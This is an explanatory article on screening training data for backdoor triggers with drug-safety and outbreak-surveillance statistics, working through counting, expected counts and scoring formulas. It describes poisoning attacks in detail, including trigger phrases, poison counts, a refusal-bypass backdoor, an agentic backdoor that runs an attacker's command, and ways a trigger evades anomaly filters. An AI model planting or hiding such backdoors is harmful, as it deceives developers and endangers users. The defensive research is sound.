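# Finding backdoor triggers in poisoned training data with methods from outbreak and drug-safety surveillance

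## How a backdoor gets into training data, and why health statistics might find it

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence pattern or a whole theme. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A common way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to add or alter training texts, which are then called poisoned examples. The target behaviour is the label or kind of output that the attacker ties to the trigger.

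Poisoned examples share a trigger that comes with the target behaviour, so the two should appear together more often than they would in clean text. Screening a training dataset for poisoned text is therefore a counting problem. Drug regulators look for a similar excess when they check whether a medicine appears too often in reports of liver failure, and city health departments do so when they check whether one neighbourhood has too many cases of fever. Both have well-developed statistical methods for this, but very few of those methods have been tested on poisoned text.

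### A clean example and a poisoned one

A dataset for teaching a model to tell good film reviews from bad ones pairs each comment with a label. A clean example might be "this movie is tasteful" with the label positive. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the nonsense word "mb" to illustrate a trigger. The attacker inserts "mb" into the comment and changes the label to negative. A model that sees enough such pairs learns to label any comment containing "mb" as negative, but still judges other comments correctly.

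Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, so a careful reader has no wrong label to catch. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive reviews in the set. The small language model they trained on this data called 99% of negative test reviews positive when the phrase was added to the end, compared with 10% without the poisoning. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model shows the target behaviour. Someone reading the 181 reviews one by one would see an odd phrase and a correct label each time. The poisoning is visible only in counts across the dataset, because the phrase appears in positive reviews and almost nowhere else.

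Datasets for text generators have no label column, so the target behaviour has to be in the text itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) began each poisoned document with up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary one. They then added a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic, whose researchers took part, has published a sample in which a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate stops at the trigger and turns into multilingual nonsense. The clean counterpart is the same article, which continues to discuss phosphate. An attacker might use this backdoor to make a model useless on any web page that contains the trigger.

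### Getting the text in

Developers first pretrain language models on enormous amounts of web text, then fine-tune them on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Anyone who can post online can add to the web text. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and a dishonest worker could slip in poisoned examples.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the usual filters for format, language and quality let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents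 in the final corpus would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is manageable with a script. The team inserted the comments into stored copies of pages and posted nothing live, so the estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters, and the real number of pages needed could be a good deal higher.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier work on pretraining attacks mostly assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data. Under that assumption, an attack that needs 0.1% of the training text needs more poisoned text as models grow, and for a large model the amount becomes implausible.

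Souly and colleagues tested this directly by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, which gave 72 models.

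The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 means the writing is visibly degraded. Models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made hardly any difference to the result. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

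Fine-tuning gave a matching result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switches its answers into German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered more than the size of the dataset. On the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate. Training the model afterwards on about 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

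The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and harder ones seem to need more. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however little clean data surrounded them, and success became common from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer, with a backdoor that would survive clean fine-tuning. The attempt failed with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the finished model issued the command on 1.4% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

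The number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour may not even be constant. In the same experiments, 50,000 documents gave a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

Even so, a screener should think in absolute numbers, meaning tens or hundreds of poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set and hundreds or thousands of poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few. Suppose the 260 billion tokens behind the 13-billion-parameter model make up 260 million documents. A team that reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. A rule that ignores anything below a fixed percentage is worse, because the attack's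 percentage shrinks as the dataset grows. Counting phrases across the whole corpus avoids both problems, and 250 is a high count for a string that should hardly occur at all.

### How surprising is a count?

Saying that a string "should hardly occur" requires a chance model, a description of how counts would vary if nothing were wrong. The standard one for rare events is the Poisson distribution. It takes a single input, the expected count λ (how often the phrase ought to occur in clean text), and gives the probability of exactly k occurrences:

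P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

If an invented phrase has an expected count of 2, the formula puts the probability of five or more occurrences at about 5%, and of eight or more at about 0.1%. Each of these is a p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing is wrong. It is not the probability that the phrase is not a trigger, which also depends on how common triggers are.

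A Poisson count typically differs from its expected value, λ, by about the square root of λ, so whether 250 poisoned documents stand out depends on how common the phrase normally is. Suppose, still as an illustration, that each document contains the phrase at most once. If we expect it in 2 documents, chance can't plausibly explain finding it in 252. If we expect it in 10,000, the typical deviation is 100, and a count of 10,250 has a p-value of about 0.006. In a screen of a million harmless phrases, about 6,000 would have p-values that low by chance. If we expect the phrase in a million documents, the typical deviation is 1,000, and an extra 250 can't be distinguished from chance variation. Detection is harder still in real text, because words cluster by topic and author. Their counts therefore vary more than the Poisson model allows, and the p-values it gives are too small.

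Finding a trigger made of common words therefore requires counting something narrower, with a small expected count. Public health has three well-established ways to narrow what is counted.

### Outcome, group and time

Drug-safety surveillance narrows the search by outcome. Doctors and patients submit reports that name a medicine and a suspected adverse event, and a disproportionality measure compares how often the two appear on the same report with how often they would by chance. Applied to text, the same method would check whether a phrase occurs too often with a behaviour. The invented phrase that would normally appear in a million documents might come just before gibberish in five of them, so another 250 documents with that pairing would be very hard to miss.

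*Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a handbook from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, explains that regulators turned to statistics because monitoring systems receive several hundred thousand reports a year, and reviewing them all by hand is no longer practical. The handbook stresses that the statistics help people find signals but do not show that a drug caused the reported events. Similarly, a phrase's high score is a reason to read the training examples that contain it, not proof that the phrase is a backdoor trigger.

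Scan statistics look for a group with too many cases, such as a hospital, district or age band. The group's boundaries aren't known in advance, so the method scores many overlapping groups and compares the highest score with the highest that chance would give. In a dataset, the group might be a website, a contractor or a batch of deliveries. The closest public health equivalent to screening a text corpus is probably the system that Nobles, Lall and colleagues built for New York City, described in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (2022). It uses triage nurses' short free-text notes from more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 hospitals, and groups cases by topic, hospital, arrival time, age and sex.

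Outbreak alarms count cases within a set period and flag a jump. A health department knows roughly how many people come in with a fever in a normal week, and it investigates when the count is well above that. A dataset that grows by monthly web crawls or weekly contractor deliveries would allow the same comparison.

Nobles and colleagues report, however, that systems comparing recent word counts with a historical baseline flag misspellings, typos and odd abbreviations too often to be practical for daily use. In a blinded review, city health officials judged 49% of a keyword method's top 500 clusters meaningful, against 64% for the team's own topic-based scan. New product names and typos appear far faster on the web than in emergency department records, so screening web text would probably produce a smaller share of meaningful clusters.

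### How far the comparison holds

The two fields line up as follows.

| Health surveillance | Text dataset | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Training example | A film comment with its label |
| Drug | Phrase | "mb" |
| Adverse event | Target behaviour | The label negative, or a run of gibberish |
| District | Data source | A website or a contractor |
| Date of onset | Date of collection | The month of a web crawl |

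The comparisons in the rows for adverse events and dates are weaker than they look. Whoever files a drug report writes down what went wrong. Labels provide the same information in a labelled dataset, but nobody has marked which documents in a pretraining corpus turn into nonsense, so a screener has to guess what the target behaviour might be before counting it. Dates are imprecise too, since a crawl in December can pick up a comment from March.

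The more serious problem is that attackers, unlike diseases, can choose a pattern that avoids detection. In one version of their attack, Hu and colleagues used any file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, since computers at the targeted company would produce such paths on their own. They wrote the poisoned documents as ordinary technical prose, such as notes on software fixes. The trained model reacted to paths absent from its training data about as often as to paths it was trained on. Hu and colleagues warn that such an attack leaves little signal for anomaly filters.

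The attack also needed many poisoned documents. The version with the ordinary-looking trigger reached a 93% success rate with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or roughly half a million documents, and every one of them tied the trigger to a command that fetched a script from the attacker's web address. A screener who counted web addresses next to download commands would have found many. Present evidence suggests that an attacker needs more poisoned documents to combine an inconspicuous trigger with an ambitious behaviour, although nobody has shown that this is unavoidable. The defender also has an advantage in timing because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender decides how to inspect it.

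### What researchers have tried on poisoned text

Of the surveillance methods, only disproportionality analysis closely resembles a method already tested on poisoned text. He and colleagues scored how strongly each word was associated with each label in four datasets, then removed the examples containing words with extreme scores. Raghuram and colleagues used word-frequency counts to identify trigger words in fine-tuning data. Both teams found the approach effective. But He and colleagues poisoned 20% of their training examples, so their success is weak evidence that the method would find 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

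Two papers have applied scan statistics or outbreak alarms to related problems, but neither screened poisoned text. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests a cumulative-sum detector, a type of alarm that health departments also use, on sequences of observations for fine-tuning a world model. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change. The detector caught crude poisoning but lost power once the attacker tuned the data to look normal. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applies subset scanning, a type of scan statistic, to a language model's internal signals to find false statements.

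As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of scan statistics, outbreak alarms or the drug-safety formulas themselves on poisoned training text. The proposal to use them this way is carried over from their use on health data. Their miss rate, the share of poisoned examples that a screen leaves in the data, is unknown.

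## Deciding what to count and what count to expect

Before applying any formula, the screener has to decide what counts as one occurrence, which phrases to count, how to recognise the target behaviour and where to get the expected count. A poor decision on any of these can hide the trigger among thousands of false alarms or leave it off the list.

### Documents, not occurrences

Drug-safety databases count reports, so a report that mentions a rash five times adds only one to the count for rashes. The equivalent for text is the number of documents that contain a phrase.

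Whether a test treats single words or whole texts as independent can change its result greatly. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares 409 fiction texts by British men and women. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. The chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences in the men's texts come from one text, while four of the women's texts contain the name. A bootstrap test, which redraws whole texts at random to see how much the totals move, gives a p-value of 0.78. In a training corpus, one long novel could push a character's name up a list of suspected triggers in the same way.

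Document counts treat long and short texts alike, a weakness that *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) points out. A 50,000-word report has far more chances to contain any given phrase than a short comment does. Average document length also differs widely between corpora. Figures in *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) work out at about 420 tokens per document for C4, a filtered set of web pages, and 1,360 for The Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code. A corpus of 260 billion tokens would therefore hold about 620 million documents of C4's average length, but only 190 million of The Pile's. To account for length, a screener can cut long documents into equal pieces or let the expected count depend on document length.

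### Removing copies first

Web text contains many copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, even though the dataset's makers had already tried to remove duplicates. They also found a group of 250,933 nearly identical pages. Typical near-copies are flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

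Duplicates inflate a score because the statistics count each copy as independent evidence. In a hypothetical fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, 10% are refusals. A phrase occurs in 40 examples, and 4 of those are refusals, the number expected by chance. If a contractor had submitted one of those four refusals 200 times instead of once, the phrase would occur in 239 examples, 203 of them refusals, when about 24 would be expected. That one repeated text would make the phrase appear in refusals more than eight times as often as expected.

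The usual tool for finding near-copies is MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping sequences (five tokens long in Lee and colleagues' version) and estimates what share of their distinct sequences two documents have in common. Comparing every pair in full would take far too long, so MinHash turns each sequence into a number with a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) and compares only the smallest numbers from each document. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the calculated chance of selecting a pair as a candidate is over 99% if the documents share 80% of their sequences and under 2% if they share 60%. A slower comparison then checks the candidates, and the screener keeps one document from each group of near-copies.

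This step would not have removed the poison of Souly and colleagues, because each of their documents had its own run of random tokens and shared little with the others besides the trigger. If an attacker instead pasted the same comment onto thousands of different pages, comparing whole pages would miss the copies, but removing repeated paragraphs would reduce them to one. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus whose makers cut 18.7% of paragraphs this way.

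Removing the copies from the training data weakens this attack. If the screener removes them only for the count, the model still trains on every copy, but the screen can't detect the attack. The screener should therefore count each group of copies once and record the group's size in a separate column.

### Which phrases to count

The screener has to count word sequences as well as single words. Counting single words is enough to find a trigger like "mb", but "tell me seriously" consists of common words and is rare only as a sequence.

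A document of 1,000 tokens contains 999 sequences of two tokens and 996 of five, so counting longer sequences takes about the same amount of work. The number of different sequences rises steeply with sequence length, though, because long ones seldom repeat. *The Pile* (2021) reports 40.2 billion different 13-word sequences in Common Crawl text. If sequences can be any length, a 1,000-token document contains about half a million of them, and *Infini-gram* (2024) gives a total of at least 2 quadrillion for a collection of 5 trillion tokens.

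Most of these sequences occur only once or twice, and a minimum count removes them. Souly and colleagues' attack on pretraining failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a screener might ignore any sequence found in fewer than 50 documents. A corpus of 260 billion tokens can contain at most 5.2 billion sequences of any one length that pass this threshold, and in practice contains far fewer. A screener who uses such a threshold is assuming that the attacker uses one fixed phrase.

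Some common rules for cleaning phrase lists would hide or remove a trigger. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a phrase count that ignores capitalization and discards phrases containing punctuation. The first rule would merge Souly and colleagues' SUDO with sudo, an everyday Linux command. The second would discard the actual trigger, which is SUDO in angle brackets. It is safer to count the unaltered text first, then count a second copy with capitals, accents and look-alike characters merged by software. The second count groups spelling variants that would each look harmless alone.

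Some triggers have no fixed words. For these, a parser can turn each sentence into a pattern of clauses or word classes, and the screener can count the patterns as if they were phrases. Such patterns tend to be common, so the screener will usually have to count how often each one occurs together with a behaviour.

### Marking the behaviour

If the data has no labels, the screener must choose likely target behaviours and use software to mark each document for them. Three candidates come from Souly and colleagues' experiments: gibberish, a switch of language, and compliance with a harmful request. Refusal of harmless requests is an obvious fourth. A small language model can mark gibberish by its high perplexity, language-identification software can mark a switch, and a larger model can judge refusals and compliance. The mark should describe only the text after the phrase, because a mark for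 the whole document would also pick up gibberish that came before it.

All of these classifiers make mistakes, and when a phrase is common, random mistakes can hide the poison. The invented phrase from the earlier example occurs in a million clean documents, five of which turn into gibberish after it, and in 250 poisoned ones. A classifier that misses 10% of the gibberish and wrongly marks 1% of clean documents would mark about 225 of the poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones by mistake. Chance alone typically moves a count of 10,000 by about 100, so the excess from the poison would be only a little over two typical deviations. If the classifier wrongly marked only 1 clean document in 10,000, it would make about 100 false marks, and the poison would be easy to detect again.

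A poor classifier is much less of a problem when the trigger is rare. If only 300 documents contain the phrase and 250 of them are poisoned, a 1% error rate will wrongly mark, on average, fewer than one of the 50 clean documents.

Mistakes that depend on the source cause more trouble because they create false alarms. Elazar and colleagues used text patterns to find phone numbers in ten corpora and checked samples of 100 matches by hand. Every match they checked in S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, was a real phone number, compared with only 7% of those in LAION-2B-en, which consists of image captions. A gibberish detector would probably be just as uneven and mark a lot of computer code, chemical names and badly scanned tables. Phrases typical of those pages would then seem to be associated with gibberish. Checking a sample of marks from each source would reveal the problem, and comparing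 documents only within a source removes much of it.

### Expected counts from the dataset itself

The simplest expected count assumes that the phrase and the behaviour have nothing to do with each other. Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, give the standard drug-safety version, which for text becomes:

E = (documents with the phrase × documents with the behaviour) / all documents

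If 400 documents contain a phrase and 2% of all documents show the behaviour, E is 8.

This goes wrong when the phrase and the behaviour are both common in the same part of the corpus. In the invented corpus below, the phrase is "segmentation fault", an ordinary error message. A programming forum in the corpus has many error logs, which the classifier marks as gibberish.

| Source | Documents | Marked gibberish | With the phrase | Expected with both | Found with both |
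|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming forum | 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Whole corpus at once | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | 1,000 | 10.9 | 91 |

Across the whole corpus, the phrase occurs with gibberish eight times as often as expected. If the screener instead calculates an expected count for each source and adds them up, the total is 90.1, and the excess disappears. Groups used this way, called strata, can also be topics or months of collection. Monthly strata keep a phrase from looking suspicious just because it and the behaviour both became common in the same year.

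Strata can also hide an attack. If all 250 poisoned documents come from one website that contains nothing else, every document in that stratum has both the trigger and the gibberish. The formula then gives an expected count of 250 × 250 / 250, or 250, the same as the observed count. It therefore makes sense to run the screen both with and without strata, and to examine the phrases whose scores drop sharply when the sources are separated.

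With many properties to adjust for, strata become too small to be useful, and the screener can use a regression instead. The regression predicts the chance of the behaviour in each document from its source, length, topic, language and date, without using the phrase as a predictor. The phrase's expected count is the sum of these predicted chances over all documents that contain it. Nobody appears to have tested either method on poisoned text. The closest proposal for ordinary text is in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023), which suggests comparing two mixed collections by shuffling tweets only with tweets and newspaper articles only with newspaper articles.

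### Expected counts from a reference corpus

A screener who has no idea what the target behaviour might be can count only the phrase itself. The screener needs a reference corpus to estimate how common the phrase ought to be, because the dataset can't show this. The expected count is the phrase's rate in the reference corpus multiplied by the number of documents in the dataset.

A phrase that never occurs in the reference has an expected count of zero, so the ratio of its observed count to its expected count is infinite whether it occurs once in the dataset or ten thousand times. Mildenberger avoids this by adding a small number, usually 1, to both counts. With a reference of 100 million documents and a dataset of 260 million, adding 1 to the reference count gives a phrase missing from the reference an expected count of 2.6, so finding it in one document is unremarkable but finding it in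 250 is notable.

Another approach treats the two collections symmetrically. In *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, Kipnis (2020) pools a word's occurrences from both collections and tests whether they are split as chance would predict. By chance, each occurrence falls in the first collection with probability p, which is that collection's share of all the other words. The method also works for word sequences. If we count documents and use the sizes above, p is about 0.72, so a phrase found in 10 documents has about a 4% chance of all 10 being in the dataset. Kipnis used the test to identify authors, and concedes that real text varies more than the chance model allows.

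### Words come in bursts

Counting documents removes repetition within a text, but related documents also repeat the same words. One news event leads to hundreds of articles containing the same name, and a hobby forum uses jargon found almost nowhere else. A Poisson model assumes that the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, but many word counts vary more than that. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), which revisits the authorship dispute over the Federalist Papers, notes that the Poisson model fits even common words such as "may" and "his" badly.

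The usual repair is the negative binomial distribution. It keeps the Poisson model within each document but lets the word's underlying rate change from one document to the next. For a mean μ, the variance becomes:

variance = μ + μ² / κ

The number κ measures how even the rate is. A very large κ gives the Poisson model, and a small κ means strong clumping. *Variable Word Rate N-grams* fits the same distribution to two-word phrases. A screener can apply the formula to batches of documents, such as monthly crawls or contractors' deliveries, and estimate κ from past clean batches. If the counts in those batches have mean m and variance s², κ is roughly m² / (s² − m).

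Suppose a phrase usually occurs in 100 documents per batch and the latest batch has 140. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation is 10 and the p-value for a count this high is about 0.0001. But if earlier batches had a variance of 1,100, κ is 10 and the standard deviation is 33. The p-value rises to 0.12, so 140 is within the ordinary variation between batches.

Estimating κ for each phrase is hard when most phrases are rare, so a screener may have to use one value for phrases of similar frequency. Datasets of one-line prompts may not need the correction, because *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (2020) concludes that a simple Poisson model is workable for very short texts. Park and Jung (2022), in *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data*, explain that drug databases contain zeros for combinations that could never occur, and that these zeros push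 the variance above the mean. A Finnish phrase in an English-only source is a similar case, so the screener should leave such a source out when estimating κ.

Shuffling avoids the need to choose a distribution. Mildenberger randomly divided 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates into two groups, so that no real difference existed. In most of the random splits, far more than 5% of words were still significant at the 5% level on a standard word-by-word test. In a similar check of 3,302 words by Lijffijt and colleagues, the chi-squared test gave unreliable p-values for 57.6% of the words, and the bootstrap test for 3.6%.

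Mildenberger solves this by repeating the random division many times and counting how often it produces a difference as large as the real one. Because the method moves whole documents, repetition within a document no longer distorts the result. If documents cluster by website, a screener would have to move all of a website's documents together.

### When an impossible count is innocent

The string from the earlier example appears in 250 documents out of 260 million and nowhere in the reference, and its expected count is 2.6. Under the Poisson model, the probability of a count of 250 or more is about 10^−390. Under a negative binomial with very strong clumping (κ = 0.5), it is still about 10^−20, which is low enough to set off any alarm.

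It would also flag many harmless strings. A busy forum member's username may appear in 250 threads. A product launched after the reference was completed will be missing from it, even if many people now write about the product. Website software adds the same footer to thousands of different posts, and removing near-copies of whole pages won't remove it. *The Pile* reports that one such instruction to forum visitors appears about 180,000 times.

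The tiny p-value rules out only that the string appeared by chance at its reference rate. The username and the product name didn't appear by chance at their reference rates either, so a stricter threshold does little to separate them from a trigger. If the corpus contained 100,000 harmless strings of this kind and one trigger, someone reading them in random order would read about 50,000 on average before reaching the trigger.

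The behaviour column separates them much better. If the classifier wrongly marks 1% of clean documents as gibberish, it will mark two or three of 250 documents containing a product name, but about 225 of 250 containing a trigger. Some innocent strings will still look suspicious on both measures. Elazar and colleagues found large groups of pages in C4 that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. A new brand name on 250 such pages would be a new string surrounded by near-gibberish, and someone would have to read the pages to find out what they were.

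### When the reference is wrong

A reference corpus can fail if it contains the same poison as the dataset. Suppose the 100 million reference documents come from the same web crawls as the dataset and are poisoned at the same rate, which would mean about 96 poisoned documents. After the usual addition of 1, the expected count rises from 2.6 to about 252, so the 250 poisoned documents in the dataset look normal. Even 10 poisoned documents in the reference would reduce the ratio of found to expected from 96 to about 9. The screener can't tell from the output that this has happened, because the only symptom is that the trigger is missing from the list of suspects.

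A reference that differs in topic or style has a much more visible effect, because the list fills with phrases that share an obvious subject or format. Mildenberger compared Irish parliamentary debates from the 1990s with those from the following decade, and the standard test flagged about 40% of 193,170 words. Burstiness explains some of that, but parliaments also discuss different things in different decades. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a word-frequency filter picked out code-block formatting. Multilingual data makes a good match even harder to find. In HPLT, the most frequent phrases in African languages are often biblical, while hotels and legal notices dominate the English side of the largest translation sets.

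A mismatched reference can also hide a trigger. If the reference consists of technical manuals, it will contain many file paths and commands, so a trigger made from a common path or command will have a high expected count even in a dataset of cooking recipes.

A screener can measure the mismatch by running the screen on a second clean sample chosen to resemble the dataset, where every flagged phrase is a false alarm. Poison in the reference is harder to test for, but comparing an old reference with a recent one helps. A reference collected before the attack can't contain the poison, but it will make every newer product name look suspicious. A recent reference will include those names, but it may also include the trigger. With both, the screener can list phrases that are far more common in the dataset than in the old reference, but about as common as in the new one. Most will be new names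 and topics, and checking which of them also come with a marked behaviour would narrow the list.

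## Scoring each phrase against a behaviour

Once the screener has counted the phrases and marked the behaviour, each phrase-behaviour pair has four counts. The drug-safety formulas and the word scores from text research turn those counts into one number. Their scores differ most for rare phrases, which make up most of any phrase list, so the choice of formula largely determines what a reviewer reads first.

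Take an invented fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, of which 1,000 end in a refusal. Phrase A is a trigger. It occurs in 60 examples, and 50 of those are refusals. Phrase B is harmless, but it occurs in only two examples and both happen to be refusals. The two-by-two table for phrase A is:

| | Refusal | No refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With phrase A | a = 50 | b = 10 | 60 |
| Without phrase A | c = 950 | d = 48,990 | 49,940 |
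| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | N = 50,000 |

For phrase B, a is 2, b is 0, c is 998 and d is 49,000. The earlier formula for the expected count becomes E = (a + b)(a + c) / N, which gives 1.2 for phrase A and 0.04 for phrase B.

The number of tables is manageable. Ten million phrases and five behaviours would need 50 million. In 2010, CIOMS judged that existing hardware could cope with drug databases of about 15,000 drug names and 16,000 event terms, which means 240 million possible tables.

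### Plain ratios

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how common the behaviour is with and without the phrase:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Phrase A is the trigger. Among examples that contain it, 83% are refusals, against 1.9% of the rest, so its PRR is about 44. Phrase B appears with refusals only by chance, but 100% of the examples that contain it are refusals, against 2.0% of the rest, so its PRR is about 50 and it ranks above the trigger.

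Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, dealt with this by setting minimum criteria: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table is from chance) of at least 4. Phrase B easily meets the last two but has too few cases. Evans and colleagues applied the criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK's database of suspected reactions and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. Screening text should produce a similar list, with many phrases that accompany refusals for obvious reasons.

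The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of percentages:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

Phrase A scores 258. Phrase B has a zero in the denominator, so its ratio is infinite. A common repair is to add one half to all four cells, but this gives the two phrases nearly equal scores, about 248 for A and 245 for B. The confidence interval separates them better. Its lower end is e^(ln ROR − 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which with the added halves is about 127 for phrase A and 12 for phrase B. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues say the usual rule requires a lower end above 1 and at least three reports, or sometimes five. Phrase B's lower end is above 1, so again only the minimum count excludes it.

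The information component (IC), which Bate and colleagues at the World Health Organization's Uppsala Monitoring Centre introduced in 1998, is the observed count over the expected count on a logarithmic scale:

IC = log₂(a / E)

An IC of 0 means the phrase and the behaviour occur together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences. Phrase A scores 5.4 and phrase B scores 5.6. The formula in the CIOMS handbook has a misprint in its denominator, A + D instead of A + B, which would give phrase A a score of −4.3.

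Text researchers call the same quantity pointwise mutual information. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that ranking strictly by it would return words that occur only once in the dataset. When 2% of examples are refusals, a / E can't exceed 50, and a phrase reaches 50 if all of its examples are refusals, even if it has only one. Every phrase that occurs just once, in a refusal, therefore ties for first place, ahead of phrase A.

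### Shrinking small counts

Minimum counts are a crude answer, because they treat three examples as no less reliable than three hundred. Shrinkage instead pulls every ratio towards a neutral value, strongly when the counts are small and hardly at all when they are large. The simplest version adds one half above and below:

shrunken IC = log₂((a + ½) / (E + ½))

Phrase A now scores 4.9 and phrase B 2.2, so phrase A, the trigger, ranks first again. The extra half multiplies phrase B's expected count by more than 13 but phrase A's by only 1.4. Norén and colleagues recommend this kind of shrinkage for any observed-to-expected ratio, because rare events with low expected counts otherwise produce spurious associations.

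Drug-safety centres usually flag a pair only if the lower end of the 95% interval around its IC is above 0. Under the probability model behind the two halves, the lower end is about 4.5 for phrase A and −0.4 for phrase B, so the rule flags only phrase A, the trigger. A pair needs at least three joint occurrences to be flagged, however small its expected count. In a real example from the CIOMS handbook, the lower end for the painkiller suprofen and back pain rose above 0 with the third report of the combination.

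Some published rules would exclude suspicious phrases if a screener applied them to text. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, uses the formula with the two halves but also requires an expected count above 3. This would exclude Phrase A, which has an expected count of 1.2. The most suspicious phrases often have very low expected counts, so any minimum should apply to the observed count instead.

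The gamma-Poisson shrinker estimates from the data how strongly to shrink. DuMouchel proposed it in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) for tables with millions of cells, mostly holding a 0 or a 1. A table of phrases against behaviours looks much the same. The method works in four steps.

1. It assumes that each joint count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the pair's true ratio of observed to expected.
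2. It describes how λ varies across all pairs with a prior, a distribution that states which ratios are plausible before anyone looks at a particular pair. The prior is a blend of two gamma distributions (flexible curves over positive numbers). One usually covers the mass of ordinary pairs and the other the few strong associations.
3. It estimates the prior's five parameters from all the pairs together: a shape α and a rate β for each gamma, and the share of pairs in each.
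4. It combines the prior with each pair's own counts to get an updated distribution for λ. The score, called the EBGM, is the geometric mean of that distribution, and the EB05 is the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability.

With a single gamma distribution as the prior, the updated mean of λ would be (α + a) / (β + E). The prior has the same effect as adding α observed examples and β expected ones, and setting both to ½ gives the earlier formula, (a + ½) / (E + ½). Blends of gamma distributions work well as priors because they can approximate a wide range of continuous distributions of positive quantities, as Kim (2026) explains in *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*.

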